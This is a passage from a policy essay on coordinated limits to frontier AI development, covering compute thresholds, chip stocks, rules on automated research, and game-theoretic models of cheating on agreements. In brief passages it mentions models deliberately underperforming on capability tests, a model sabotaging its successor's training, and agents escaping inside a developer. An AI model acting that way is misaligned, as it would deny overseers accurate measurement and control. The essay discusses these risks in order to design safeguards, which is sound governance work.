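A cap on training compute might also change how fast algorithmic progress erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains at large scale to the adoption of the transformer architecture and to a better balance between model size and training data. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. Epoch AI infers that much apparent progress came from training ever larger models with a few good ideas, and much of the rest from better data, some of it produced by other models. If developers stopped scaling up, both sources would weaken. But a developer that cannot make progress by adding compute has a strong reason to move its researchers to work on efficiency. Nobody has observed the industry under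 such a cap, so the parties should set a date for revising it instead of relying on a formula.

### Longer reasoning and other gains after pre-training

A training cap is also based on the assumption that training compute largely determines what a model can do. Since late 2024, developers have weakened that link by using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, to teach models to reason at length before they answer. This reasoning takes inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses each time it runs.

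Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that an operation used for reasoning training adds a different amount of capability from one used for pre-training. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, reports that reasoning training improved results on some mathematics and science tests by as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would. *How well does RL scale* attributes most of the benefit to longer reasoning and little to the reinforcement learning itself, which improves answers of a fixed length only slowly. If that is right, much of the recent progress came from computing done when the model is used, which a training cap does not cover.

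The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* distinguishes between using inference compute to run models for customers and using it within developers' own training programmes. Ruiloba Portilla looked for evidence on both. A developer that uses a tenth of the training compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute to reach the same performance, although the token counts in one worked example imply only about 14 times. At the higher rate, matching a model trained with 1,000 times the compute would take about 16,000 times as much inference compute. In practice, performance levels off long before that, and larger models gain more from each extra token on the hardest tasks, so a training cap still limits what customers can get from a model.

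The use of inference to produce training data is harder to dismiss. A model could reason at length to produce excellent examples, the developer could train a new model of the same size on them, and the new model could produce better examples still. The cost of running a standard set of tests has fallen about 73-fold a year, so the inference this requires is getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that developers have made this cycle work, but a cap that ignores the compute used to generate training data would still allow it.

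Customers and governments can also make a model more capable. *Position* (Arthur Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls such improvements "non-model gains". Its examples include software that lets models use tools and work in teams, and restricted assets such as classified data. DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. The paper concludes that rules about models remain useful but need support from rules about companies, cloud providers and the systems that others build on the models.

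### Thresholds in law and in a draft treaty

Two compute thresholds already have legal force, but neither forbids anyone to train a model. The draft by Scher and colleagues does.

| Rule | Line | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model. |
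| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning | The developer must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If its revenue exceeds $500 million a year, it must also publish and follow a safety framework. |
| Draft agreement | 10²² FLOP | The developer needs advance approval, with American and Chinese inspectors on site. |
| Draft agreement | 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Ban |
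| Draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Draft agreement | 16 H100s or their equivalent in one cluster | The chips must be in a declared and monitored facility. |

The 10,000-chip run in the first example would cross the European line after 29 days and never reach the Californian one. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* defends such lines as one of the best available ways to pick out potentially risky models for closer scrutiny. A line used for that purpose can be rough. If it catches a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork, and if it misses a dangerous one, the authorities can still classify that model using other indicators under the EU Act, as Fenwick notes. A cap can't be as rough, because it would prevent a harmless model above it from being built. So the fact that a number works well as a trigger for reporting is not evidence that it would work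 as a cap.

The draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is well below what frontier developers use, and about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model (about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take two years to reach the ceiling at full speed, or about five years at 40 per cent utilisation.

One reader objected online that these limits are too low. He argued that the largest training runs had used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP without causing a catastrophe, and that 16 chips at half speed would need nearly 2,000 years to repeat one. He calculated that even if methods improved tenfold, a cluster of 64 chips would still need about 50 years. The draft's defenders replied that he was measuring against the current frontier although the ceiling was 10²⁴ FLOP, and that lower-precision arithmetic would double the chips' speed.

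MIRI defends the low ceiling by arguing that nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take, and that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. It also expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect. If training efficiency improved tenfold each year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP two years later would achieve as much as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP when MIRI chose the number. The low ceiling fits the draft's aim of stopping general AI from advancing for decades. It does not suit rivals who intend to keep developing AI at a slower pace, because it would ban them from doing so.

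### The total stock of chips

The parties could limit how many chips each developer owns or rents, instead of counting the operations in each training run. This slows everything a developer does with its chips, and large data centres are hard to hide. A developer could still rent from an undeclared supplier or replace its chips with faster ones, so the limit should include rented machines and count computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

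A freeze on construction would take effect slowly, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site alone should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. The freeze would also disrupt some developers' plans more than others. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The distinctive advantage of a freeze is that it prevents developers from stockpiling computing power. If they stop large training runs but keep buying chips, they can resume with far more computing power than they had when they stopped.

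A stock limit lets a developer move chips from serving customers to research. It also might not prevent runaway progress. Tadepalli defines a software intelligence explosion as AI progress that keeps accelerating while the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed. In his model, this happens only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles both the share of research tasks that AI can perform and the output it produces per unit of compute. His central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the share of tasks and 1.07 for output per unit of compute, which is barely above the threshold of one.

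Both conditions held in 49 per cent of his simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating that figure as a probability, and his model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which could be a bottleneck. Neither condition includes the number of chips, so in the model, halving their number postpones an explosion but cannot rule one out.

### Automated AI research

If the main fear is that AI will improve itself faster than people can supervise, a limit can apply directly to AI research. The simplest method is to cap the number of research staff, but companies can relabel researchers as product engineers. A staff cap also becomes less effective as AI takes over researchers' tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, about 60 per cent of the research work still left to humans becomes automatable. That length has doubled about every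 131 days since 2023.

A week after the "Pacing the Frontier" statement, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed four measures for the United States in *How to pace the US frontier*. The proposal assumes that the federal government would enforce them, though the group thinks an agreement between companies might be enough for some.

The simplest limit is a temporary pause. Developers would have to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers, and leave any compute they could not sell idle. They could prepare by generating training data in advance, and their human researchers could still make models cheaper to run.

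A second option sets minimum shares of compute, with at least 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Since much research serves both safety and capability, developers would publish the code and results of their safety research, apart from approved exceptions. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then pay the full cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The group would begin with a safety minimum of about 5 per cent and raise it once the publication rules worked. Developers might also get customers to generate training data for them, so the rules would bar developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' conversations.

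A limit set as a percentage of a developer's compute allows more computation as the total grows. Five per cent of a site as large as Colossus 2 is already 75,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. Suppose a developer cut research from 40 per cent of its compute to 5 per cent, an eightfold reduction. If its total compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of chips sold each quarter has, its research compute would return to its old level in 27 months. AI Futures Project concedes that most of the delay from constant percentages comes at relatively low capability levels, when delay is least valuable. It would adjust the percentages as measured capability rises.

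The third option limits research tools. Developers could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule would slow progress more as research accelerates, because a nine-month-old model would then be further behind the newest ones. People who doubt that AI will speed up research have less reason to object, since they would expect the rule to change little. The rule would also let customers use new models before developers could use them to build the next ones, and it would delay when a model could sabotage its successor's training. It is hard to decide which uses count as AI research, especially when the same coding assistant works on products and experiments. AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this rule or the minimum shares.

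Its fourth option is a ceiling on risk itself. Embedded evaluators would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe, and the company would have to keep that chance below a ceiling such as 1 per cent a month. A developer could comply by using safer methods or by slowing down. Three companies that each stayed at the ceiling for 18 months would together run a risk of about 42 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁴). The proposal also relies on the evaluators' judgement, and the group admits that companies would press them for low estimates and that a hostile government could abuse the system. Of the four options, thezvi prefers this one in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, with a minimum for safety compute as a complement.

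The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that favours faster innovation, proposes a more conditional approach in its report on automated AI research. The first step would be to specify which research activities could cause severe harm, and the level at which they could do so. If a developer crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move compute and staff from those activities to safety research or to wider use of existing AI. Capabilities might still improve much faster than they do today.

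IFP thinks the evidence justifies preparation but not yet a slowdown. AI can do a growing share of research tasks, but in August 2026 Epoch AI's benchmarks showed no recent acceleration in capability. So most of IFP's 23 recommendations are things a government would want whether or not it ever controlled the pace of AI development. The recommendations include public reporting on how far developers have automated research, at least $84 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and a data centre built to test verification technology.

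IFP's "if-then" form lets optimists and pessimists sign the same shared limit while disagreeing about whether its conditions will ever be met. But thresholds set after careful analysis may come too late if research accelerates as suddenly as the pessimists fear. The nine-month rule needs no such threshold, and on present evidence it is the better starting point for addressing this danger.

### Measured capability

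A limit on capability does not weaken as training methods improve, because it applies to the result whatever method produced it. One possible measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, so a limit of 7 points a year would halve the pace. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. An agreement about automated research would do better to use the software engineering score, since a developer could otherwise keep its combined score down while improving at software engineering.

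Developers could also train a model to do badly on the test. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually catch this by training the model further on the relevant tasks and checking whether hidden abilities emerge. This would miss abilities that depend on tools or data nobody has yet given the model. Developers get a score only after training, so a limit based on it can prevent them from using or releasing a dangerous model but not from creating one.

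### Release dates and deployment

Release dates are public, so anyone can check whether developers observe a minimum interval between models. The interval gives customers, security teams and regulators time to adapt. However, a developer can get around the limit by presenting a new model as a minor update or a limited preview, and the limit doesn't restrict training or internal use. Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolated recent release dates to one new frontier model a day by January 2027, and suspected that by then developers would keep new models private by default. The extrapolation is crude, but a limit on releases would push developers toward keeping models private.

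Deployment intensity is easier to limit gradually. Aguirre proposes a ceiling of 10²⁰ operations a second for running an AI system, about the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips. Producing one token takes roughly two operations per parameter, so a model with 500 billion parameters could generate 10⁸ tokens a second under this ceiling, enough for two million copies working at once at 50 tokens a second each. This limit also erodes as inference becomes more efficient. Tadepalli gives most weight to an estimate that the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test falls about 3.2-fold a year. At that rate, the same ceiling could support more than six million copies of similar quality after a year.

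Limiting a developer's external use of compute can increase its internal use. Suppose a developer uses 60 per cent of its chips for customers and 40 per cent for research. If an agreement halves external use without limiting internal use, the developer can move the spare chips to research, which then has 75 per cent more compute. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wants a minimum for external use where others would set a maximum. A cap on customers' use makes sense when the danger comes from misuse or large-scale disruption, but it needs a matching limit on internal use.

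An inspector can use a developer's own records to check how many copies of a model are running inside the company or how much inference compute they use. The developer might avoid a limit on internal use by moving the work to a contractor or describing research as testing. Such a limit would still cover dangers that a limit on release dates would not, such as the Hugging Face attack, which began in OpenAI's own tests.

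| Danger | Quantity that suits it best | What the limit would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A new model is far more capable than its developer expected | Compute per training run, with a cap that falls as methods improve | Sudden gains in efficiency; training data from longer reasoning |
| AI research accelerates beyond human supervision | Age of the models used for research, or research compute as an absolute amount | Research disguised as product or safety work |
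| Agents escape or cause damage inside a developer | Internal deployment: number of running copies | A small number of very capable agents |
| Criminals use a model for attacks | Measured capability in the relevant field, tested before release | Abilities that emerge with new tools; stolen models |
| Workers and institutions have too little time to adapt | Release dates and outside deployment | Growing use inside the developer |
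| Developers stockpile chips and race when the limit ends | Total computing stock | Better methods saved up during the limit |

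## Estimating what a developer would gain by breaking the limit

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei also preferred that, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement", as the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) report in *Racing to Ruin*. The difficulty depends on two amounts. The defection gain is how much more a developer gets by breaking the limit than by keeping it when the others keep it. Exposure is how much a developer that keeps the limit loses when another breaks it. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 6 if both slow down, 8 if it races alone and 1 if it slows down alone, so the defection gain is 2 and the exposure is 5.

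If developers would gain almost nothing by breaking the limit, it is probably unnecessary. The exception is a stag hunt, where each developer prefers to comply only if its rivals do, and so needs to see what they are doing. A large gain explains why no developer slows down alone, but it also means that a promise to slow down will fail without checks and penalties. A developer that cites fierce competition to justify an agreement therefore cannot rely on goodwill to keep it.

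### When keeping the limit pays

Suppose developers earn profits each quarter under a limit with no end date, and that they all go back to racing for good once they discover a breach. Let

- *c* be a developer's quarterly payoff while everyone keeps the limit,
- *g* its payoff while it cheats undiscovered,
- *n* its payoff once the race resumes,
- *d* the detection lag in quarters, and
- δ the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit a quarter from now.

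A developer that always keeps the limit gets *c* every quarter, worth *c*/(1 − δ) today. One that cheats gets *g* for *d* quarters and *n* from then on, worth [*g*(1 − δ^*d*) + *n*δ^*d*]/(1 − δ). Keeping the limit is at least as good when *c* ≥ *g*(1 − δ^*d*) + *n*δ^*d*, which rearranges to

δ^*d* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*g* − *n*).

The numerator is what a developer gains each quarter by cheating, and the denominator is what it loses each quarter once the others find out. The left side shrinks as the lag grows, because later punishment counts for less.

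With the invented values *c* = 10, *n* = 6, *g* = 16 and δ = 0.9, the threshold is 6/10, or 0.6. The limit holds with a lag of four quarters, because 0.9⁴ = 0.66, but fails with a lag of five, because 0.9⁵ = 0.59. Keeping the limit is worth 100 in total, while cheating is worth 94 with the four-quarter lag and 101 with the five-quarter lag. The limit is more fragile when a developer is less patient, perhaps because it is short of cash or expects the agreement to collapse anyway. At δ = 0.8, the longest lag at which the limit holds is two quarters.

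These figures assume that a developer caught cheating returns to the race on equal terms. If it keeps a lasting lead worth 9 a quarter, the threshold rises to 6/7, or about 0.86, and only a one-quarter lag is safe. If the lead is worth more than 10 a quarter, the developer is better off after discovery than it was under the limit, so no lag is short enough to deter cheating without a further penalty.

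A penalty *F*, payable on discovery, changes the condition to

δ^*d* ≥ (*g* − *c*)/(*g* − *n* + (1 − δ)*F*).

With a penalty of 20, equal to two quarters' profit under the limit, the longest safe lags are as follows.

| After discovery, the cheat | No penalty | Penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Races on equal terms (*n* = 6) | 4 quarters | 6 quarters |
| Keeps a lasting lead (*n* = 9) | 1 quarter | 3 quarters |

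With a four-quarter lag, the penalty would have to be about 21.5 to deter a developer from breaking the limit to gain a lasting lead, or about 43 if a court would impose it only half the time.

A developer's exposure, meaning what it loses if a rival cheats, determines whether it should join. Suppose an honest developer earns 2 a quarter while a rival cheats for four quarters, and 6 a quarter once the race resumes. Its total is 46 instead of 100, so its exposure is 54. It would get 60 if everyone raced from the start, so joining makes sense if the developer thinks the chance of such a breach is below about 74 per cent. If the rival's lasting lead leaves the developer with only 3 a quarter afterwards, its exposure rises to 73 and joining makes sense only if the chance is below 54 per cent.

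The threat of resuming the race deters cheating less if the limit has a fixed end. If a single pause lasts six months and cheating takes four months to detect, a developer that starts cheating in the last four months won't be caught until the pause is over, when the race would have resumed anyway. A one-off pause therefore needs a penalty that the parties can still impose after it ends. A wait that applies afresh to every new model, like the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes, has no such final period.

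Meeting the condition also does not guarantee cooperation. If every developer expects the others to race, racing is still its best response.

### Leads, customers and automated research

An assessor can start replacing the invented numbers by measuring how close the developers are. In September 2026, OpenAI's two-point lead over Anthropic on the Epoch Capabilities Index equaled about seven weeks of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year. The index doesn't include unreleased models. When developers are this close, three months of secret work at full speed could change who leads. That increases both what a developer would gain by breaking the limit and what it would lose if a rival broke it.

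A developer that stops usually stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains that a follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, and that it has less left to learn as it catches up. If *u* is the ratio of borrowed progress to the follower's own when the leader stops, then

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u*.

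If borrowed progress is about four times the follower's own, a six-month lead lasts 12 months. Rival frontier developers probably depend less on one another. If borrowed progress is half the follower's own, a seven-week lead lasts only about nine weeks.

The next input is how far a cheat could advance before discovery. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a figure from METR that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. Suppose an agreement halves this pace, and every developer starts with models that can handle two-hour tasks. After eight months, an honest developer's models can handle four-hour tasks and a cheat's can handle eight-hour tasks. If the cheat is discovered after four months, its models can handle tasks only 1.4 times as long as an honest developer's can. To estimate the profit from this lead, the assessor has to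 judge how many customers would pay for the difference.

How much a developer would gain by breaking the limit depends on how readily customers switch. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by a fixed factor, e^κ, with κ set at 0.075. A laboratory three months ahead of two level rivals then wins 39 per cent of the time instead of 33, and one a year ahead wins 55 per cent. If κ were twice as large, these chances would be 44 and 75 per cent. Gan chose the value of κ that would lead racing laboratories to spend half their compute on research, rather than estimating it from customer data.

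An assessor with access to sales records could estimate κ directly. Suppose a developer releases a model three months before two equal rivals match it and wins 40 per cent of new contracts, while each rival wins 30 per cent. Then κ is ln(40/30)/3, or about 0.1. Contract lengths also matter, because a customer tied in for a year cannot switch in response to a three-month lead. The assessor could also check OpenAI's and Anthropic's records to see whether customers left during or soon after the companies' training pauses in August and September 2026. If few did, the gain from a breach of similar length is probably small.

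Automated AI research could make a short lead last and turn it into a large difference in capability. Gan supposes that research with the same computing power becomes ten times as fast between the point when AI first automates machine learning engineering and the point when it surpasses human scientists. At full speed, the first half of the progress between these milestones takes 15 months and the second half takes three. A three-month lead therefore means little at the start, but if two developers stay three months apart throughout, the follower is only halfway when the leader finishes.

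A follower can reduce the leader's advantage by learning from the leader. The follower in *Agreements Have a Clock* closes about 11 per cent of the gap each month this way, but a cheating developer has a strong reason to hide its methods. In Gan's calculations, halving the rate at which ideas spread lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15.

The 2026 evidence on whether AI progress is accelerating is mixed, so an assessor should estimate the developer's gain both with and without a lasting lead. The estimate with a lasting lead should get more weight when the limit is on automated research, because a developer that breaks that limit gains the automated research that would make its lead last.

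### What slow or hidden information does to a race

The payoffs also depend on how dangerous the race is, although the simple condition treats them as fixed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's released models are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Each new model stays hidden and earns nothing for a fixed time before release. Each firm keeps pace with safety research until it sees that the other has gone faster, and then races forever.

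Whether this arrangement can last depends on the danger and on how long models stay hidden. The table below applies the paper's formulas to invented numbers. In this example, racing raises a firm's own profits at a rate of 20 per cent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 10 per cent. Safety research advances half as fast as a racing firm, and firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year.

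| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest hidden period at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 7.5% | About 32 months |
| 10% or more | Any length |

When the risk is 4 per cent, racing is so profitable that perfect transparency would not help. Neither firm wants to get ahead of safety at 10 per cent, even if it could do so secretly, so checking makes a difference only somewhere in between. Sacks and Amodei disagree about how dangerous AI is, so they should also disagree about how much checking a limit would need. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, who could report on models before release and so shorten the hidden period. But their model assumes that the firms know the true risk and face no third competitor.

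Delay also harms a firm that has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops cannot start again, and its rival learns of the decision only after a random delay. Meanwhile the rival keeps advancing, takes profits from the firm that stopped and adds to the danger. If the delays are long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, which would not happen if each could see the other's decision instantly. Inspectors therefore need to confirm compliance quickly as well as catch breaches. A small reduction in delay may not help, though, when each firm is moderately confident that the other is rational, because it can tempt both to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

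Imperfect checking can remove the incentive to cheat. Gan considers two countries that each get a payoff of 2.5 if both pause. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other finds out in time and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of timely discovery reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or 32 per cent. This is the same ratio as in the repeated-game condition, with a chance of discovery in place of a delay. At that threshold, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, which may be unacceptable if a single success is disastrous.

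Closely matched rivals need more monitoring because they have less time to respond if one cheats. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If two developers are exactly equal, one that cheats moves ahead at once, and no amount of monitoring can deter it unless a lead must be substantial to be worth anything. Frontier developers are closer to these last two cases than to the main example.

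The time to respond to a violation also shrinks while everyone complies, because the parties keep adding chips during the pause and a secret programme can use them all. In the main example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of a pause to 5.7 months two years later, even though the visible gap stays the same. Checks that were adequate at the start may therefore become inadequate, which is a reason to limit the total stock of chips as well as research.

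The threat to resume racing is not always credible. When Gan assumes that a resumed race would carry an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leader prefers to keep waiting even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it until about six months of further safety research have made a race less dangerous. A fine avoids this problem because collecting it doesn't require restarting the race.

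### Which developer is most tempted

Developers differ in how much they would gain by breaking the limit, and the leader would not necessarily gain the most. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to deploy a technology that they could learn to use more safely by waiting. The state that is behind holds back until it catches up if the two are only moderately hostile or if it has little chance of winning. If it is capable and badly wants to beat its rival, it cuts corners on safety. Safety improvements can also backfire, because a state may respond by using a more powerful version of the technology.

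*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that supports the same conclusion. Participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. How people play a simplified game is weak evidence of how companies with boards and lawyers behave, but the result suggests that an assessor should estimate the gain separately for the strongest developer that is not in the lead.

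A developer's beliefs about its rivals can affect its choices in the same way as real differences between them. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that must each trade safety against performance, and varies what they know about one another's capabilities. In this model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. The journal version (2024) adds that a state may invest too much in capability if it overestimates its rival, while a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. A developer that wrongly believes its rivals are cheating could break the limit even though it would gain little by doing so.

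The parties can also reward a follower for keeping the limit. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Suppose the shared discoveries are worth 2 a quarter in the earlier example, and a follower that cheats keeps receiving them until the leader finds out. Then *c* rises to 12 and *g* to 18, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the longest safe lag increases from four quarters to six.

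### If nobody can measure the gain

These calculations depend on the profits from a secret breach, which are hypothetical, and the developers who know most about them have reasons to mislead. A company may exaggerate the competitive pressure it faces to get permission to coordinate, or play down its temptation to cheat to get lighter supervision. An assessor can at least require the company to use one estimate for both purposes, and compare that estimate with the forecasts the company gave its board or investors.

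It also helps to work backwards. Instead of estimating *g*, the assessor can ask how large it would have to be to break the limit. The condition rearranges to *g* ≤ (*c* − δ^*d* *n*)/(1 − δ^*d*). With *c* = 10 and δ = 0.9 as before, and no penalty, the limit survives as long as a cheat's quarterly payoff is no higher than these figures:

| Detection lag | Equal terms after discovery (*n* = 6) | Lasting lead (*n* = 9) |
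|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 46 | 19 |
| 2 quarters | 27 | 14.3 |
| 4 quarters | 17.6 | 11.9 |
| 8 quarters | 13 | 10.8 |

If the parties can discover a breach within a quarter and the cheat gains no lasting lead, cheating has to more than quadruple a developer's profits before it is worthwhile. An assessor can rule out a gain that large without precise measurement. If detection takes eight quarters and the lead lasts, a gain of 8 per cent is enough, and no available estimate could rule that out. The faster breaches are detected, the less precisely an assessor needs to know the gain. When plausible estimates fall both above and below the gain that would make cheating profitable, the designer should shorten the detection lag or add a penalty, and the assessor should treat the limit as unproven until that is done.

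### If the winner takes everything

Another objection is that no penalty can deter a developer that expects to win everything. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, develops this argument for two states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform every human cognitive task. The AI is worth *V* and costs *I* to deploy. It is safe with probability π, and otherwise causes damage *D* to both states. If the follower gets a share *S* of the prize, the payoffs are

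leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected damage is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* exceeds *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π], however large the disaster is. Suppose π = 0.9, *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000, *S* = 0 and *V* = 50. The leader expects to lose 65 and the follower 100, so each state rushes to deploy something that both expect to be harmful. Tan calls the range of values where this happens the "suicide region". He predicts that smaller disasters will not slow the race, since they leave the prize intact.

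The argument holds only if somebody will deploy. An agreement adds the possibility that nobody does, which is worth 0 in this example. If a state trusts the other to wait, deploying would replace that 0 with an expected loss of 65, so the state has nothing to gain by cheating. The size of the disaster also matters again, because deploying would beat waiting only if *V* were above 122, or above 1,122 if *D* were ten times as large.

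In a model that RAND published in 2025, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that cooperation can be stable when the harm from a misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan acknowledges this result but replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas his are already racing. Already being in a race makes an agreement harder to start, because each side must see the other slow down before it can trust the agreement, but the two sides could still keep it.

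The gain from breaking the limit may also be less certain than the objection implies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that no competitor knows in advance that it will win, and that espionage or independent discovery could prevent any one of them from monopolising advanced AI. The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that neither company believed a few weeks would decide the outcome, though the pauses are not evidence of what either would do if AGI seemed within reach.

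Reducing the prize may work better than increasing the penalty. In Tan's example, guaranteeing the follower just under 48 per cent of the prize would eliminate the suicide region. Tan also proposes making a developer liable for twice the shared damage, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Gan likewise finds that most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for the prize. In his model, a racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it cuts accumulated risk by 8.3 points, and the contest accounts for 7.5 of those points. Under a common rule, the same laboratories would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 points. The exact split depends largely on the racing speed Gan assumed.

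If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and the contest would end, but foreign rivals could use the discoveries too. Profit sharing has a different drawback, because it gives companies less reason to compete at all. The White House accord of September 2026 includes neither measure. It also sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan concludes that it doesn't change what each laboratory gains by going faster.

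Penalties may not deter a breach in the final stage of a race, because a developer that wins decisively may be beyond the reach of courts and rivals. If a three-month breach could decide the race permanently, inspections every six months would come too late, however large the fine. The parties would then need controls that stop a prohibited training run before it finishes.

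## Testing whether the limit binds all competitors equally

Checks and penalties work only on developers that have joined a limit, and few will join one that burdens them much more than it burdens their rivals. A limit can be equal in three senses. It can set the same number for every developer, such as a 60-day wait. It can require each developer to give up a similar share of its profits or planned progress. Or it can leave the order of the developers, and the distance between them, unchanged.

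A rule that is the same for every developer can still burden some more than others. A 60-day wait before each new model lengthens a four-month release cycle by half but a yearly one by only a sixth. A limit on automated research most affects the developer that has automated the largest share of its research, and a cap on deployment most affects the one with the most customers.

Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", which promises developers that they would keep their current ranking. That promise makes a limit easier to join. Frank makes the same point about antlers, since an animal with smaller antlers is at no disadvantage if its rivals' antlers shrink too. But customers gain when a better company overtakes the leader, so a rule that preserves the ranking is fair to developers at customers' expense.

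### Three developers under three rules

Suppose developers A, B and C use 10, 5 and 1 units of compute this year. Next year A and B plan to double their compute, and C plans to quadruple its own. The percentages show how far below its plan each developer would be under each rule.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Planned for next year | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Uniform cap of 5 | 5 (−75%) | 5 (−50%) | 4 (0%) |
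| 30% cut for all | 7 (−65%) | 3.5 (−65%) | 0.7 (−83%) |
| Growth of at most 50% | 15 (−25%) | 7.5 (−25%) | 1.5 (−63%) |

Under the uniform cap, B immediately matches A's compute and C nearly does. A still has the models it trained with 10 units, so its lead in products may last a while, but it has the most reason to refuse or break this rule.

The 30 per cent cut looks fairer because it treats A and B alike and preserves A's twofold lead over B. But C loses most, because its compute stays at a tenth of A's when it would otherwise have reached a fifth. If training a competitive model takes at least 0.8 units, the cut also pushes C out of the market.

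A cap on growth freezes the same ratios and prolongs A's lead. B planned to reach A's present level in a year, but at 50 per cent growth it needs almost 21 months. C needs 5.7 years to reach 10 units, instead of 1.7 at its planned rate. A percentage cap would keep a newcomer with no compute at zero, so this kind of rule needs a starting allowance.

A fixed yearly addition spreads the burden more evenly. If each developer may add 2 units, A, B and C will have 12, 7 and 3 units next year, which is 40, 30 and 25 per cent below their plans. A's lead over C drops from tenfold to fourfold.

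Besides these percentages, each developer will compare what it would earn under the limit with what it would earn in the race. In the earlier notation, it gains from the limit only if its own *c* exceeds its own *n*. For example, A might earn 10 a quarter under the limit and 6 in the race, while C would earn 1 and 2. The limit then raises their combined profits from 8 to 11, but C still has reason to stay out because its own profit falls from 2 to 1. To bring C in, the parties have to change the rule or give C something in return.

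### Unequal tonnage in 1922

The naval powers of the 1920s did both. In November 1921 the American Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed that they stop building battleships and keep their fleets in roughly the proportions they had already reached. The Washington Naval Treaty, which five countries signed in February 1922, set these totals for capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers):

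| Country | Tons | Share of the American total |
|---|---|---|
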